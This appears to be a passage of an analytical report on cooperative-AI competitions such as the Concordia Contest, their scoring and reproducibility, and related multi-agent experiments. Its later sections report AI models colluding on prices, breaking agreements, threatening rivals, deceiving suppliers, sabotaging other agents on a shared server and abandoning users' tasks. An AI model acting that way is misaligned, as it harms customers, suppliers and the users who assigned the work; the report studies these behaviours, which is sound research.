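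An earlier tournament illustrates how much such scores depend on the opponents. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) records that in March an agent listed as the default came first out of three with 5,155 points, ahead of two simple strategies. On the later leaderboard, an agent also listed as the default came last with 1,245. The organisers may have changed the program or the scenarios in between. If they didn't, the same agent fell from first to last because it faced better opponents.

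For 2027, ANAC plans a league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team with a third party. The score will depend on what the team achieves. This is closer to the foundation's idea of cooperative intelligence than any of the 2026 leagues, though the third party's results will presumably not count toward the score.

### The competitions side by side

| Competition | What entrants submit | Who supplies the model | Partners in the test | What the winner is best at |
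|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot (2023) | A program that moves players on a grid | Entrants, who usually train it | Copies of itself and background players | Gaining most per focal player |
| Concordia (2024) | A scaffold | Organisers (Gemma 2) | Copies of itself and background players, then other finalists | Gaining more than other agents |
| MIT (2025) | A prompt | Organisers (GPT-4o-mini) | Every other entry | Gaining much while leaving partners satisfied |
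| GLEE (2026) | An agent, or a person's own play | Apparently entrants | Agents and people | Apparently gaining most |
| ANAC, Automated Negotiation League (2026) | A program | No language model needed | Other entries | Gaining most while deceiving the opponent |
| ANAC, Human-Agent Negotiation League (2026) | A program that can exchange text | Entrants | People | Apparently gaining most |

The MIT competition is the only one whose ranking directly included how the other side felt about the result. An agent can't win any of the competitions just by benefiting the group. A practical reason is that an agent that accepts every offer would please its partners and nearly always reach a deal, so ranking agents by their partners' results would reward giving everything away. Ranking by the group's total, including the agent's own gain, avoids that problem, but in the chair negotiation every deal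 between $40 and $120 has the same total.

The choice of partners also determines what we can learn from a result. When entries play only one another, as in the MIT final, the partners are varied and nobody has designed them to be easy or difficult, but a strategy's success depends on what others submit. If most participants had written prompts like The Art of the Deal, Therapist 2.0 would have had fewer agents to charm. Background players let the organisers control the mix of partners and include types that no entrant would submit, such as a naive altruist. But the results then depend on which types the organisers choose, and Megamind's fall in the Concordia final suggests that success with such players may not carry over to other teams' agents.

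Concordia and Melting Pot are also the only two of these competitions that tested groups. A negotiation between two parties ends when one walks away, and the one who walks away shares the loss. In a strike or a shared orchard, a freeloader can stay and benefit from what the others do. The MIT finding that warmth helps negotiators may therefore not extend to such cases. Warmth helped by preventing impasses, but a friendly worker who always strikes cannot prevent a colleague from going to work.

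Vaccaro and colleagues promised to release all the transcripts, prompts and results once a journal accepted their paper. Others could then re-rank the 197 prompts by what their partners earned, or by the lower of the two results in each negotiation, and see whether NegoMate still ranks first.

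## What others could use after the contest

Researchers need a test they can still run to evaluate a new agent, whereas they can re-rank old negotiations from the transcripts alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation wanted the Concordia Contest to provide such a test. It advertised the contest as a "benchmark for cooperative AI" and hoped researchers would come to agree on how to measure cooperation.

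Suppose a researcher builds a scaffold in late 2026 and wants to claim that it cooperates better than Cha's winning agent. She needs the same version of the simulator, the contest's scenarios to practise on, and others that stayed hidden while she worked. If her scaffold uses a newer model, she has to be able to connect it to the simulator. She also needs an up-to-date leaderboard and other researchers who report scores on the same test.

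| What a shared test needs | What the contest offers | Does it meet the need? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Concordia 1.8.9, which remains available | Yes |
| Published scenarios | Scenarios and evaluation scripts in the public code | Yes |
| Hidden scenarios | The 14 scenarios of the final, since published | No longer |
| A way to run new models | Connections to the models of 2024 | Only with extra programming |
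| A maintained leaderboard | A leaderboard on Codabench during the contest | The organisers describe no arrangement for later entries |
| People who report scores | The organisers' own results for 25 entries and the baseline | Not established |

### What the organisers released

The contest's code kept changing until the end. Google DeepMind took it from version 1.8.0 to version 1.8.9 between 17 September and 25 November 2024, according to release notes copied by Ecosyste.ms. State Formation, one of the five substrates, joined the library only on 19 October, about a month after the development phase opened. A researcher who uses an earlier version could therefore be running a different contest.

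Version 1.8.9 contains the substrates, the scenarios, and the scripts that run agents and calculate their Elo ratings. Since October 2024, users have also been able to set a seed, a number that lets different researchers run a scenario with the same random choices, although the language model may still answer differently. The entrants' agents come separately, and Smith and colleagues explain that users must add them to the library's agent "factory" before running them.

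Smith and colleagues also write, in the checklist that accompanies their report, that they "do not release any data". If this includes the logs and the scores of individual runs, anyone outside the organising team would have to run the contest again to check how often the top agents broke promises or how much Megamind's results varied.

Google DeepMind published the Melting Pot contest's scenarios and background players in June 2024, according to its *Releases* (2024) for the Melting Pot library. A few days later it added the contest results and updated the evaluation notebook to use them, so that newcomers could compare their agents with earlier ones. Concordia's release notes up to March 2026 list no similar addition.

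The Melting Pot release also shows why publication is useful and why a published test still needs maintenance. According to its notes, the organisers had set up two of the competition's scenarios wrongly. In December, Google DeepMind corrected a background player in one Clean Up scenario and deleted a scenario from another substrate because it duplicated an existing one. These may be the same two faults. An average that includes the duplicate is not quite comparable with one that leaves it out.

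### Running a newer model

In principle, a researcher can replace Gemma 2 without rewriting the scaffold. But the code in version 1.8.9 that connects to other companies' models assumes they work as they did in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) for Concordia records some of the later repairs. In August 2025, the developers set the temperature for OpenAI's models, which controls how random the answers are, to 1.0 because GPT-5 crashed at any other value. They also had to adapt the code because OpenAI's models no longer accepted terminators, strings that tell a model where to stop writing. To run such a model in the contest's version, a researcher has to make the same repairs.

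Moving the contest to the current library would avoid this but create other work. Version 2.0 replaced the factories that the entrants' agents rely on, and in February 2026 Google DeepMind deleted all files it had marked as outdated.

The researcher must also decide which parts of the simulation should use the newer model. The focal agent, the game master, the reward model and probably the background players all rely on a language model. If a scaffold scores 0.43 with Gemma 2 in every role and 0.60 with a newer model in every role, the agent may have become a better negotiator, or the game master may have become better at passing on messages, such as Dev's warning about the closed pub.

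She can learn more by changing only the focal agent's model. If the score then rises to 0.50, changing the agent's model accounts for 0.07 of the gain, and the other 0.10 appears only when the rest of the simulation changes too. In February 2026, more than a year after the contest, Google DeepMind added an option to the library's generic simulation that lets users give agents and game masters different models.

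Keeping Gemma 2 as the game master makes new scores easier to compare with those from 2024. But a small model may misread the more complicated arrangements that a stronger agent proposes, and at some point the test would measure how well an agent makes itself understood by Gemma 2.

### Publishing a hidden test

The organisers had good reasons to publish the held-out scenarios, since without them nobody could check the rankings, find faults like those in Melting Pot, or see whether the background players offered real opportunities to cooperate. They appear to have waited until publication could no longer affect the contest. Version 1.8.9, which came out after the deadline for final submissions, added another time and place for Reality Show and updated scripts for the final evaluation.

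Once the scenarios are public, however, a developer can read how the background players behave. If a merchant always refuses the first offer and accepts the second, the developer can have her agent open with an absurd offer and follow it with a greedy one. The agent will do well in that scenario but may lose the sale when it meets a merchant who walks away from absurd offers.

A newer language model could have a similar advantage without its developer intending it, if the training data included Concordia's code or the organisers' report. Gemma 2 doesn't have this problem because Google released it before the contest's scenarios came out, so it is a good model for replicating the old results. Results from newer models would be more interesting, but those models may have been trained on this material.

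The organisers could have published half of the scenarios and kept the other half secret. But that would have left seven hidden scenarios, fewer than two per substrate. If scenario averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the standard error of an agent's overall average would rise from 0.053 to

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.076$$

and it would be harder to tell good agents from mediocre ones.

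Writing new hidden scenarios for each round would work better, and others can do this by varying the published substrates, as the organisers did for the final. Scores on new scenarios would not be directly comparable with the 2024 average of 0.426, because the new ones might be easier. But the organisers released the entrants' agents, so a new organiser could rerun some of them as a reference. If Cha's agent scored 0.40 on the new scenarios and the researcher's scaffold scored 0.46 with the same model, that would be evidence of progress on problems neither team had seen.

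A leaderboard with hidden tests needs someone other than the researcher to write the scenarios, keep them secret and run the agents. It therefore needs staff and computing time for as long as people use it, whereas the contest needed them for a few months.

### Later work with Concordia

New agents can be compared with the 2024 entries only if they are scored on the contest's own scenarios or play with the old agents in new runs. Papers that only cite Smith and colleagues' definition of cooperative intelligence, or only build their own simulations in Concordia, have not used the contest's test, so their results cannot be compared with those of the entries.

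The clear examples of later work use the library or other tests. The United Nations University team presented a web application at the SIMULTECH 2026 conference in Porto that helps people build their own simulations, but it doesn't add to the contest's results. The simulation of building and trading houses also used the library for a separate question.

Concordia's flexibility encourages research groups to design their own evaluations. In its post on version 2.0, the Cooperative AI Foundation described the library as a way to create environments "tailored to your specific goals" and pointed readers to a tutorial on designing evaluations. This helps a researcher with a particular question, but if every group uses a different evaluation, nobody can tell whose agent cooperates best.

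The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) presents results for four social dilemmas with fixed choices from CoopEval, the benchmark in which models can agree on contracts or choose mediators. These dilemmas are much easier to run on a new model than the contest's scenarios because no game master has to interpret what players attempt.

The two seem to be linked by one researcher. Smith and colleagues list Emanuel Tewolde among the contest's notable participants, and CoopEval's first author seems to be the same person. The foundation's primary aim was to build a community of researchers, and a participant who went on to develop a benchmark is the kind of result it wanted, though Tewolde might have done this work without the contest.

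Melting Pot, an older library, has been used to build a new benchmark called Molten Pot. According to a seminar notice posted by NataliaFA for the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2026, Molten Pot uses five Melting Pot substrates and about a terabyte of recorded play to test agents that learn only from such recordings and cannot practise with others. The notice does not mention the 2023 contest's scenarios, so the re-analysis that inferred abilities from the contest submissions is a clearer example of researchers learning more from the contest itself.

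A shared test is useful because researchers can easily find one another's scores, but the Concordia Contest has no established place for reporting new ones. Someone may have run its scenarios in a little-noticed paper.

### How the foundation judged its contests

In her announcement of the foundation's impact report, Tilli writes that 74% of those who attended the 2024 summer school said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. She adds that most participants in a retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations.

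For the contest, she gives only the numbers of participants and submissions. The organisers surveyed the final teams, but Smith and colleagues report mainly on the teams' methods and difficulties, not on whether they planned to keep working on cooperation. That question would have taken almost no effort to add and would have addressed the primary aim directly.

A week after Tilli's post, the Cooperative AI Foundation assessed the contest's contribution to the planned technical report. It counted 15 entries that had performed better than the best baseline, but the later statistical analysis showed only five clear improvements. The foundation also wrote that participants had pushed the boundaries of the Concordia code and offered insights into what it could do. This is plausible, since many people used the library intensively while its developers were still fixing faults.

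The Melting Pot contest gives some idea of what the Cooperative AI Foundation was willing to pay for such results. Its list of grants includes $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT for a contest to develop a benchmark of cooperative intelligence. With 117 teams and 672 submissions, that is about $1,147 per team, or $200 per submission. The prize pool was $10,000, so most of the grant must have paid for other things, but the foundation does not publish a breakdown.

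The foundation's list, last updated on 19 December 2024, includes no Concordia Contest grant. The published sums for prizes, travel and computing total at most $53,000. That total excludes the organisers' working time, which may well have been the largest cost, so the two contests' budgets can't be compared.

The foundation was also paying for other ways to measure cooperation:

| Recipients | Grant | Planned measurement work |
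|---|---|---|
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | $450,000 | A benchmark of language models' negotiation, deception and moral reasoning in conversations with people |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman | $347,424 | Faster and more standardised evaluation of how cooperative agents are |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | $293,574 | Environments for studying how agents develop cooperative norms, such as for sharing a common resource |

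Together these grants are worth about $1.09 million, eight times the Melting Pot grant, although they also pay for research beyond measurement. The foundation evidently did not expect one contest to settle how to measure cooperation. Chakraborty and Wellman's project is particularly relevant because it aims to measure how creatively and competently agents promote others' welfare, which the Concordia Contest's ranking by individual returns measured only indirectly.

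### Rivals who gain from each other's losses

The Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced a second Concordia Contest on its blog as of 9 September 2026, but it did publish a proposal for improving such competitions, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026). In it, Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that ranking players against the opponents they meet gives them a reason to harm one another.

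Oesterheld's argument applies to the final of the Concordia Contest, although he does not discuss the contest. Suppose two finalists meet in a scenario and are about to score 0.50 and 0.52. The first agent spoils its rival's deal, which lowers the rival's score by 0.05 and its own by 0.01, so it wins by 0.49 to 0.47. If Elo compares these two scores, the first agent's rating rises even though both agents have done worse. Oesterheld expects this problem to be greater with few participants, because each opponent is then more likely to be a serious rival, and the final had only six. The earlier stage avoided the problem because entries met background players and copies of themselves, none of which competed with them for a place.

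His solution is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each agent plays only against agents from the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own group, so harming an opponent doesn't improve its rank. The drawback is that the organisers learn less about each agent, since with 40 entrants it would meet 20 others instead of 39.

A strike with five workers would need one more scoring rule. If one agent from the first group plays with four from the second, those four compete with one another for rank and could gain from spite. The organisers could prevent this by counting only the score of the agent from the first group and running separate simulations to score the second group. This would require many more simulations to produce the same number of scores.

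Oesterheld points out that if the agents are published, an outsider could have them all play one another and announce a different winner. Entrants who care about that ranking too would again have a reason to be spiteful. Organisers could make this harder by withholding the agents, but others could not then use them as a reference for new scenarios.

Oesterheld also considers publishing only the order of the agents, without their scores, so that outsiders cannot combine the two groups into one ranking. He acknowledges that this would hide whether the second-best agent was nearly as good as the best. In the Concordia Contest, it would have hidden that the top five entries in the first stage were only 26 Elo points apart.

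## What part frontier developers played

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could do more with a good test of cooperation than anyone else because they can change a model before releasing it. If a developer learned that its next model usually promised to join a strike and then went to work, the developer could train the model further or warn customers.

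A developer can build the software for a contest, fund it, help organise it, enter it, report a score on its scenarios, or run those scenarios on a model before release. Building, funding or organising a contest shows that the company, or some of its staff, thought the research worthwhile. Reporting a score or testing an unreleased model would show that the company trusted the contest to measure its own products.

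| Involvement in the Concordia Contest | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the tools | Built Concordia; Google also supplied Gemma 2 | No role on record | No role on record |
| Paying | Co-sponsor | Not a listed sponsor | Not listed sponsors |
| Organising | 7 of the 14 organisers | One organiser also worked there | None listed |
| Entering | No entrant on record | No entrant on record | No entrants on record |
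| Reporting a score | Co-wrote the report on the entries, all of which used Gemma 2 | Not established | Not established |
| Testing a model before release | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Google DeepMind's share of the work

Seven of the 14 organisers listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's contest page worked at Google DeepMind, and three worked at the foundation. Natasha Jaques, one of five advisory board members, also held a post at Google DeepMind. The company and the foundation were the only sponsors. The contest page does not list how much each contributed.

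The organisers also chose a Google model, Gemma 2, for every entry to run on. Smith and colleagues compared it with other companies' models but publish no figures, so outsiders can't check whether a group with fewer Google employees would have chosen differently. Because of this choice, even Google learned only about scaffolds on a small model it had already released.

The seven organisers from Google DeepMind were research scientists, research engineers, a research manager and a designer of research environments. Their involvement is good evidence that the company supported research on cooperation. It is much weaker evidence that the teams preparing Google's main Gemini models for release paid attention to the results, because one group in a large company can easily build a test that another group never uses.

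### The organiser from Anthropic

The contest page lists Akbir Khan, one of the organisers, as a researcher at Anthropic and a doctoral student at University College London (UCL). The foundation names UCL as a collaborator but not Anthropic, which isn't a sponsor either. Khan may therefore have taken part as a UCL student, or in his own time. His involvement shows that at least one person at Anthropic knew the contest well, but not that the company approved it, paid for his work on it or used the results.

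### Who the entrants worked for

Smith and colleagues include a table of 70 participants with their affiliations. No one in it gives a frontier developer as their employer.

| Affiliation | People |
|---|---|
| University, in some cases together with another employer | 39 |
| Independent | 22 |
| Research organisation outside a university | 5 |
| Company only | 4 |

Three of the four people in the last row worked for Bancolombia, a Colombian bank, and the other is Hyeonggeun Yun, who came third. One of the university entrants also worked for Coframe, a small company, and another for a US Army research laboratory.

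This table leaves out 127 of the 197 participants, and its "independent" label is unreliable. It lists as independent both Taehun Cha, the winner, who was a doctoral candidate at Korea University, and Peter Stone, a well-known professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Smith and colleagues took the affiliations partly from the survey after the contest, so some people listed as independent may only have left the question blank. If so, an OpenAI employee who left it blank would also be listed as independent.

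That leaves 48 people with a named employer or university. Suppose five of the 197 participants worked for frontier developers, and the 48 were a random sample of the whole group. The chance that none of the five would be among them is

$$\frac{149 \times 148 \times 147 \times 146 \times 145}{197 \times 196 \times 195 \times 194 \times 193} \approx 0.24$$

So the table could easily omit a handful of such employees, though it would almost certainly include some if there had been 30. But the 48 are not a random sample. Smith and colleagues chose people with notable contributions, so a developer's employee who entered once for fun would probably not have qualified.

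The rules gave developers little reason to enter as companies. Every agent had to run on Gemma 2, so a team from OpenAI could not have entered a GPT model. It could have written a scaffold, but a win would have shown only that OpenAI's staff were good at getting a Google model to negotiate. That no developers appear among the known entrants is therefore not evidence that they thought cooperation unimportant.

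A second track could have reversed the arrangement by running a different model from each developer on the same scaffold. Developers would have learned how their models compared, although the scaffold might have suited some models better than others.

### Scores on the contest's scenarios

It is unclear whether any developer has reported a score on the contest's scenarios since 2024. A score would naturally appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests run on it. It could also appear in a research paper, perhaps as a single row in a long table.

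If a thorough search found no developer reporting scores on the contest's scenarios, that would be fairly good evidence that none advertises such scores, but poor evidence that none has ever run the scenarios. Developers do not publish all their tests, and the scenarios are public code that a company can run without telling anyone. A company might also describe the result as a test "in a simulated marketplace" without mentioning the contest.

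Google DeepMind would have found it easiest to run the scenarios, since its staff wrote many of them as well as the simulator. It fixed Concordia to work with GPT-5, which suggests that somebody was running much newer models in the library by August 2025, but the fixes don't show which simulations those models ran in.

### Rival vending machines

Developers have a more obvious interest in competitions that test the models themselves. Google's Kaggle platform has a Game Arena in which models play one another at games such as chess, though chess players gain nothing by cooperating. Vending-Bench Arena, by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, is closer to the Concordia Contest because its players can trade, make agreements and break them.

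Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-model test that the Arena grew out of. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs chooses the models and runs the games, so developers don't need to enter.

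In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran six Arena games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to a detailed account in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the vending machines stood on a busy tourist street in San Francisco, and the models wrote to one another under human pseudonyms. Each model knew the others were AI systems, but not which ones.

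Each bottle cost the agents $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Claude Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it step in, fine Claude Opus 5 or disqualify the model.

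A small invented example shows why the cut was tempting. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and divide themselves equally when prices are equal. At $2.15, each model sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50 a day. A model that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and earns

$$90 \times (2.14 - 1.50) = 57.60$$

for a day, a gain of $38.10. If the others match the new price and everybody stays there, each earns $19.20 a day, so the cheat gives up only 30 cents a day for its $38.10. If the quarrel instead drives the price down to $1.60, each earns $3 a day, and the cheat has lost its whole gain within three days. Whether cheating pays depends on how the others respond, as it did with the conditional strikers at the mill.

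According to Inc. Russia, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six games and broke 11 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. These counts do not show which model was least reliable, because they are given without the number of agreements each model made. Claude Opus 5 also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offered them discounts only if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

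The management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so no agreement was enforceable. In the CoopEval benchmark, models cooperated most when they could sign binding contracts, so the lack of enforcement may partly explain why these agreements failed so often.

It is also unclear whether breaking the agreements was bad. The models had agreed to keep prices up at their customers' expense, which is illegal for real sellers in many countries. Such collusion is the unwelcome kind of cooperation that the Cooperative AI Foundation wants to control, and customers would have been better off if all three models had broken the agreement at once. The Arena's score doesn't address this question because it counts only money, and readers have to judge the models' honesty from what they wrote to one another.

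In its account of these games, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. That figure comes from the test with one model at a time, where it was the highest average until GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the same test, roughly four times Astra's average. The Concordia Contest has no such human baseline, though an estimate is less informative than results from people who have played.

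### A change of models and a change of behaviour

Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of the three newer models colluded in four Arena games, though all three still deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7, from xAI, had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

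| Model | Average balance alone (six runs) | Average balance in the Arena (four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Competition hurt Claude Opus 5.5 the least, and it finished just ahead of Grok 4.7, which had beaten it when each ran a machine alone. Four games are too few for a $164 difference to mean much.

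Four games without collusion suggest that its absence was more than luck. If these models colluded in half of all games, they would go four games without colluding only about 6% of the time. But all three models had changed since the summer, so the cause could be better training in one of them or the lack of a partner willing to propose a cartel. Andon Labs could distinguish between these explanations by putting one new model in a game with two of the old ones.

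The models in the summer games recognized that they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers also acknowledged that the test is more a source of individual observations than a sound basis for comparing the reliability of different models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, still takes the behaviour seriously. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that today's models can.

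### Whether developers cite the Arena

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have found the Arena useful. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), he cited its results on X in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The article contrasts GPT-5.5's clean tactics with Claude's lies to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News is a secondary source, and a post on X is much less substantial than a developer's own test report. But if the account is correct, the Arena let OpenAI show that its model had beaten a competitor's, which the Concordia Contest could not offer a developer. Relying on one such result is risky, since five months later an OpenAI model was keeping goods it had not paid for.

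Andon Labs is not entirely independent of the companies whose models it tests. By August 2025 it had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and it could charge fees for help with tasks such as restocking. Futurism reports that it had worked with Anthropic on an earlier vending machine project. These ties don't appear to have made it lenient towards Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5 broke the most agreements in the summer games.

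### Anthropic's own experiments

Developers can also build their own tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, describes a series of experiments on groups of AI agents. Anthropic mostly gave several generations of its Claude models the same task and compared the models, whereas the Concordia Contest kept the model fixed and compared scaffolds.

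In one experiment where the agents had a common goal, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (pieces of text of roughly a word each). Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, Anthropic judges the two methods roughly equal per token. The two methods had 12 flaws in common, so the separate agents found nine that the group missed.

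Groups of up to 80 agents also spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that they then abandoned. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes into the game. The games were poor whichever model the agents used, so smoother teamwork did not lead to better games.

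Several other experiments put agents in mixed-motive situations like those in the contest.

#### Prices and promises

In an experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same product, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the cent after Anthropic removed every direct channel, by watching a public list.

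In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players could talk, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic sees this as a general problem, because copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one agent makes a mistake, the others make it too. In another experiment, agents that shared a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

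This matters for the contest's resident mode. Copies that cooperate easily because they reason alike can also fail together, and a good resident score does not show how close they came to failing.

#### Facts that only one agent knows

Two experiments tested whether agents know whom to believe. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned, but it could identify the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped and the lies would eventually contradict true reports. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

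In the second experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but facts known to only one agent each showed that the other was better. Groups of agents running Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in between 17% and 36% of trials, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

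Those are very low figures. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting at random would give the better option a majority in

$$\frac{4 + 1}{16} \approx 31\%$$

of trials. For most of the models, then, the discussion was of little or no use, and for some it was probably harmful. Anthropic's experiment isolates the difficulty of sharing hidden information far better than the contest's tag for it did, because the single agent with all the facts shows what the group could have achieved.

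The two experiments also require opposite habits. An agent that distrusts unusual reports will catch more liars but will also ignore Dev. Anthropic therefore argues that making a model generally more trusting or more suspicious would solve one problem while worsening the other.

#### Three agents and one server

In one experiment, three copies of a model worked on the same server, each translating the same program into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each soon found that somebody kept undoing its work, assumed this was deliberate, and began to sabotage the others. Agents locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own software as another agent's.

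Anthropic ran 120 trials of up to four hours for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended without a settlement or with one agent forcing the others out. However, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner.

Some of the truces are as hard to score as the strikes at the mill. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed test and keep the fastest version. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, privately expected the test to favour it. The other two accepted defeat and gave up the tasks their users had set. This looks like successful cooperation, because the group ended up with one working program and no further sabotage. But two of the three agents failed by the standard of individual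 returns, which probably determined the contest's scores.

### What connects the experiments with the contest

Anthropic's account does not mention Concordia or the contest. The similar subjects are weak evidence of a connection, because economists studied price agreements and the Prisoner's Dilemma long before language models existed. The company also says it based the shared-server experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Khan's role as an organiser is a possible link, but nothing on record connects him with these experiments.

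The experiments also leave largely unanswered the main question Concordia's organisers had, which was how an agent treats unfamiliar partners. Anthropic's agents mostly met copies of themselves. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. The scripted scouts come closest to the contest's background players. Anthropic could test how Claude treats unfamiliar partners by having its agents share the server with models from OpenAI and Google.

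Anthropic chose its own experiments, ran them on its own models and decided what to publish. It published results that reflect badly on those models, including sabotage by all of them in the shared-server experiment. But when a company designs a new test for every question, its models are hard to compare with those of other developers. The contest's fixed scenarios would have allowed such a comparison if other developers had run them too.

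### A larger fund with the same partner

Google DeepMind kept working with the Cooperative AI Foundation after the contest. On 11 June 2026, the foundation announced a research fund of up to $10 million in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funding agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund. The foundation did not state in the announcement how much each partner is contributing.

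The fund supports research on the risks that arise when large numbers of agents deployed by different people and companies interact. Independent researchers, academics and institutions could apply for up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. The fund's total of $10 million is about 143 times the $70,000 that the foundation offered for the contest's prizes, travel grants and computing credits.

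One of the fund's four priorities is to build realistic, reproducible environments for testing groups of agents, such as virtual marketplaces. The contest tried to provide something similar. The other three priorities cover how networks of agents behave, systems that let agents establish identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents in use.

The fund and the contest have people in common. Lewis Hammond, who helped organise the contest, signed the fund's announcement as the foundation's research director. He and four other contest organisers, including Khan, also helped write a 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises the report's criticism that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. The fund's announcement makes much the same argument, that work on the safety of individual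 models is not enough.

This suggests a lasting partnership and consistent concerns, but it does not show that the contest led to the fund. The announcement does not mention the contest, and the foundation had already worked with Google DeepMind's software for the Melting Pot contest in 2023. The partners might well have set up the same fund without the Concordia Contest.

Applications closed on 9 August 2026, and the foundation expected to announce the awards in the autumn. A grant for a testbed that reuses the contest's scenarios or runs its entries against newer agents would be the first clear sign that the contest had influenced how the money was spent.
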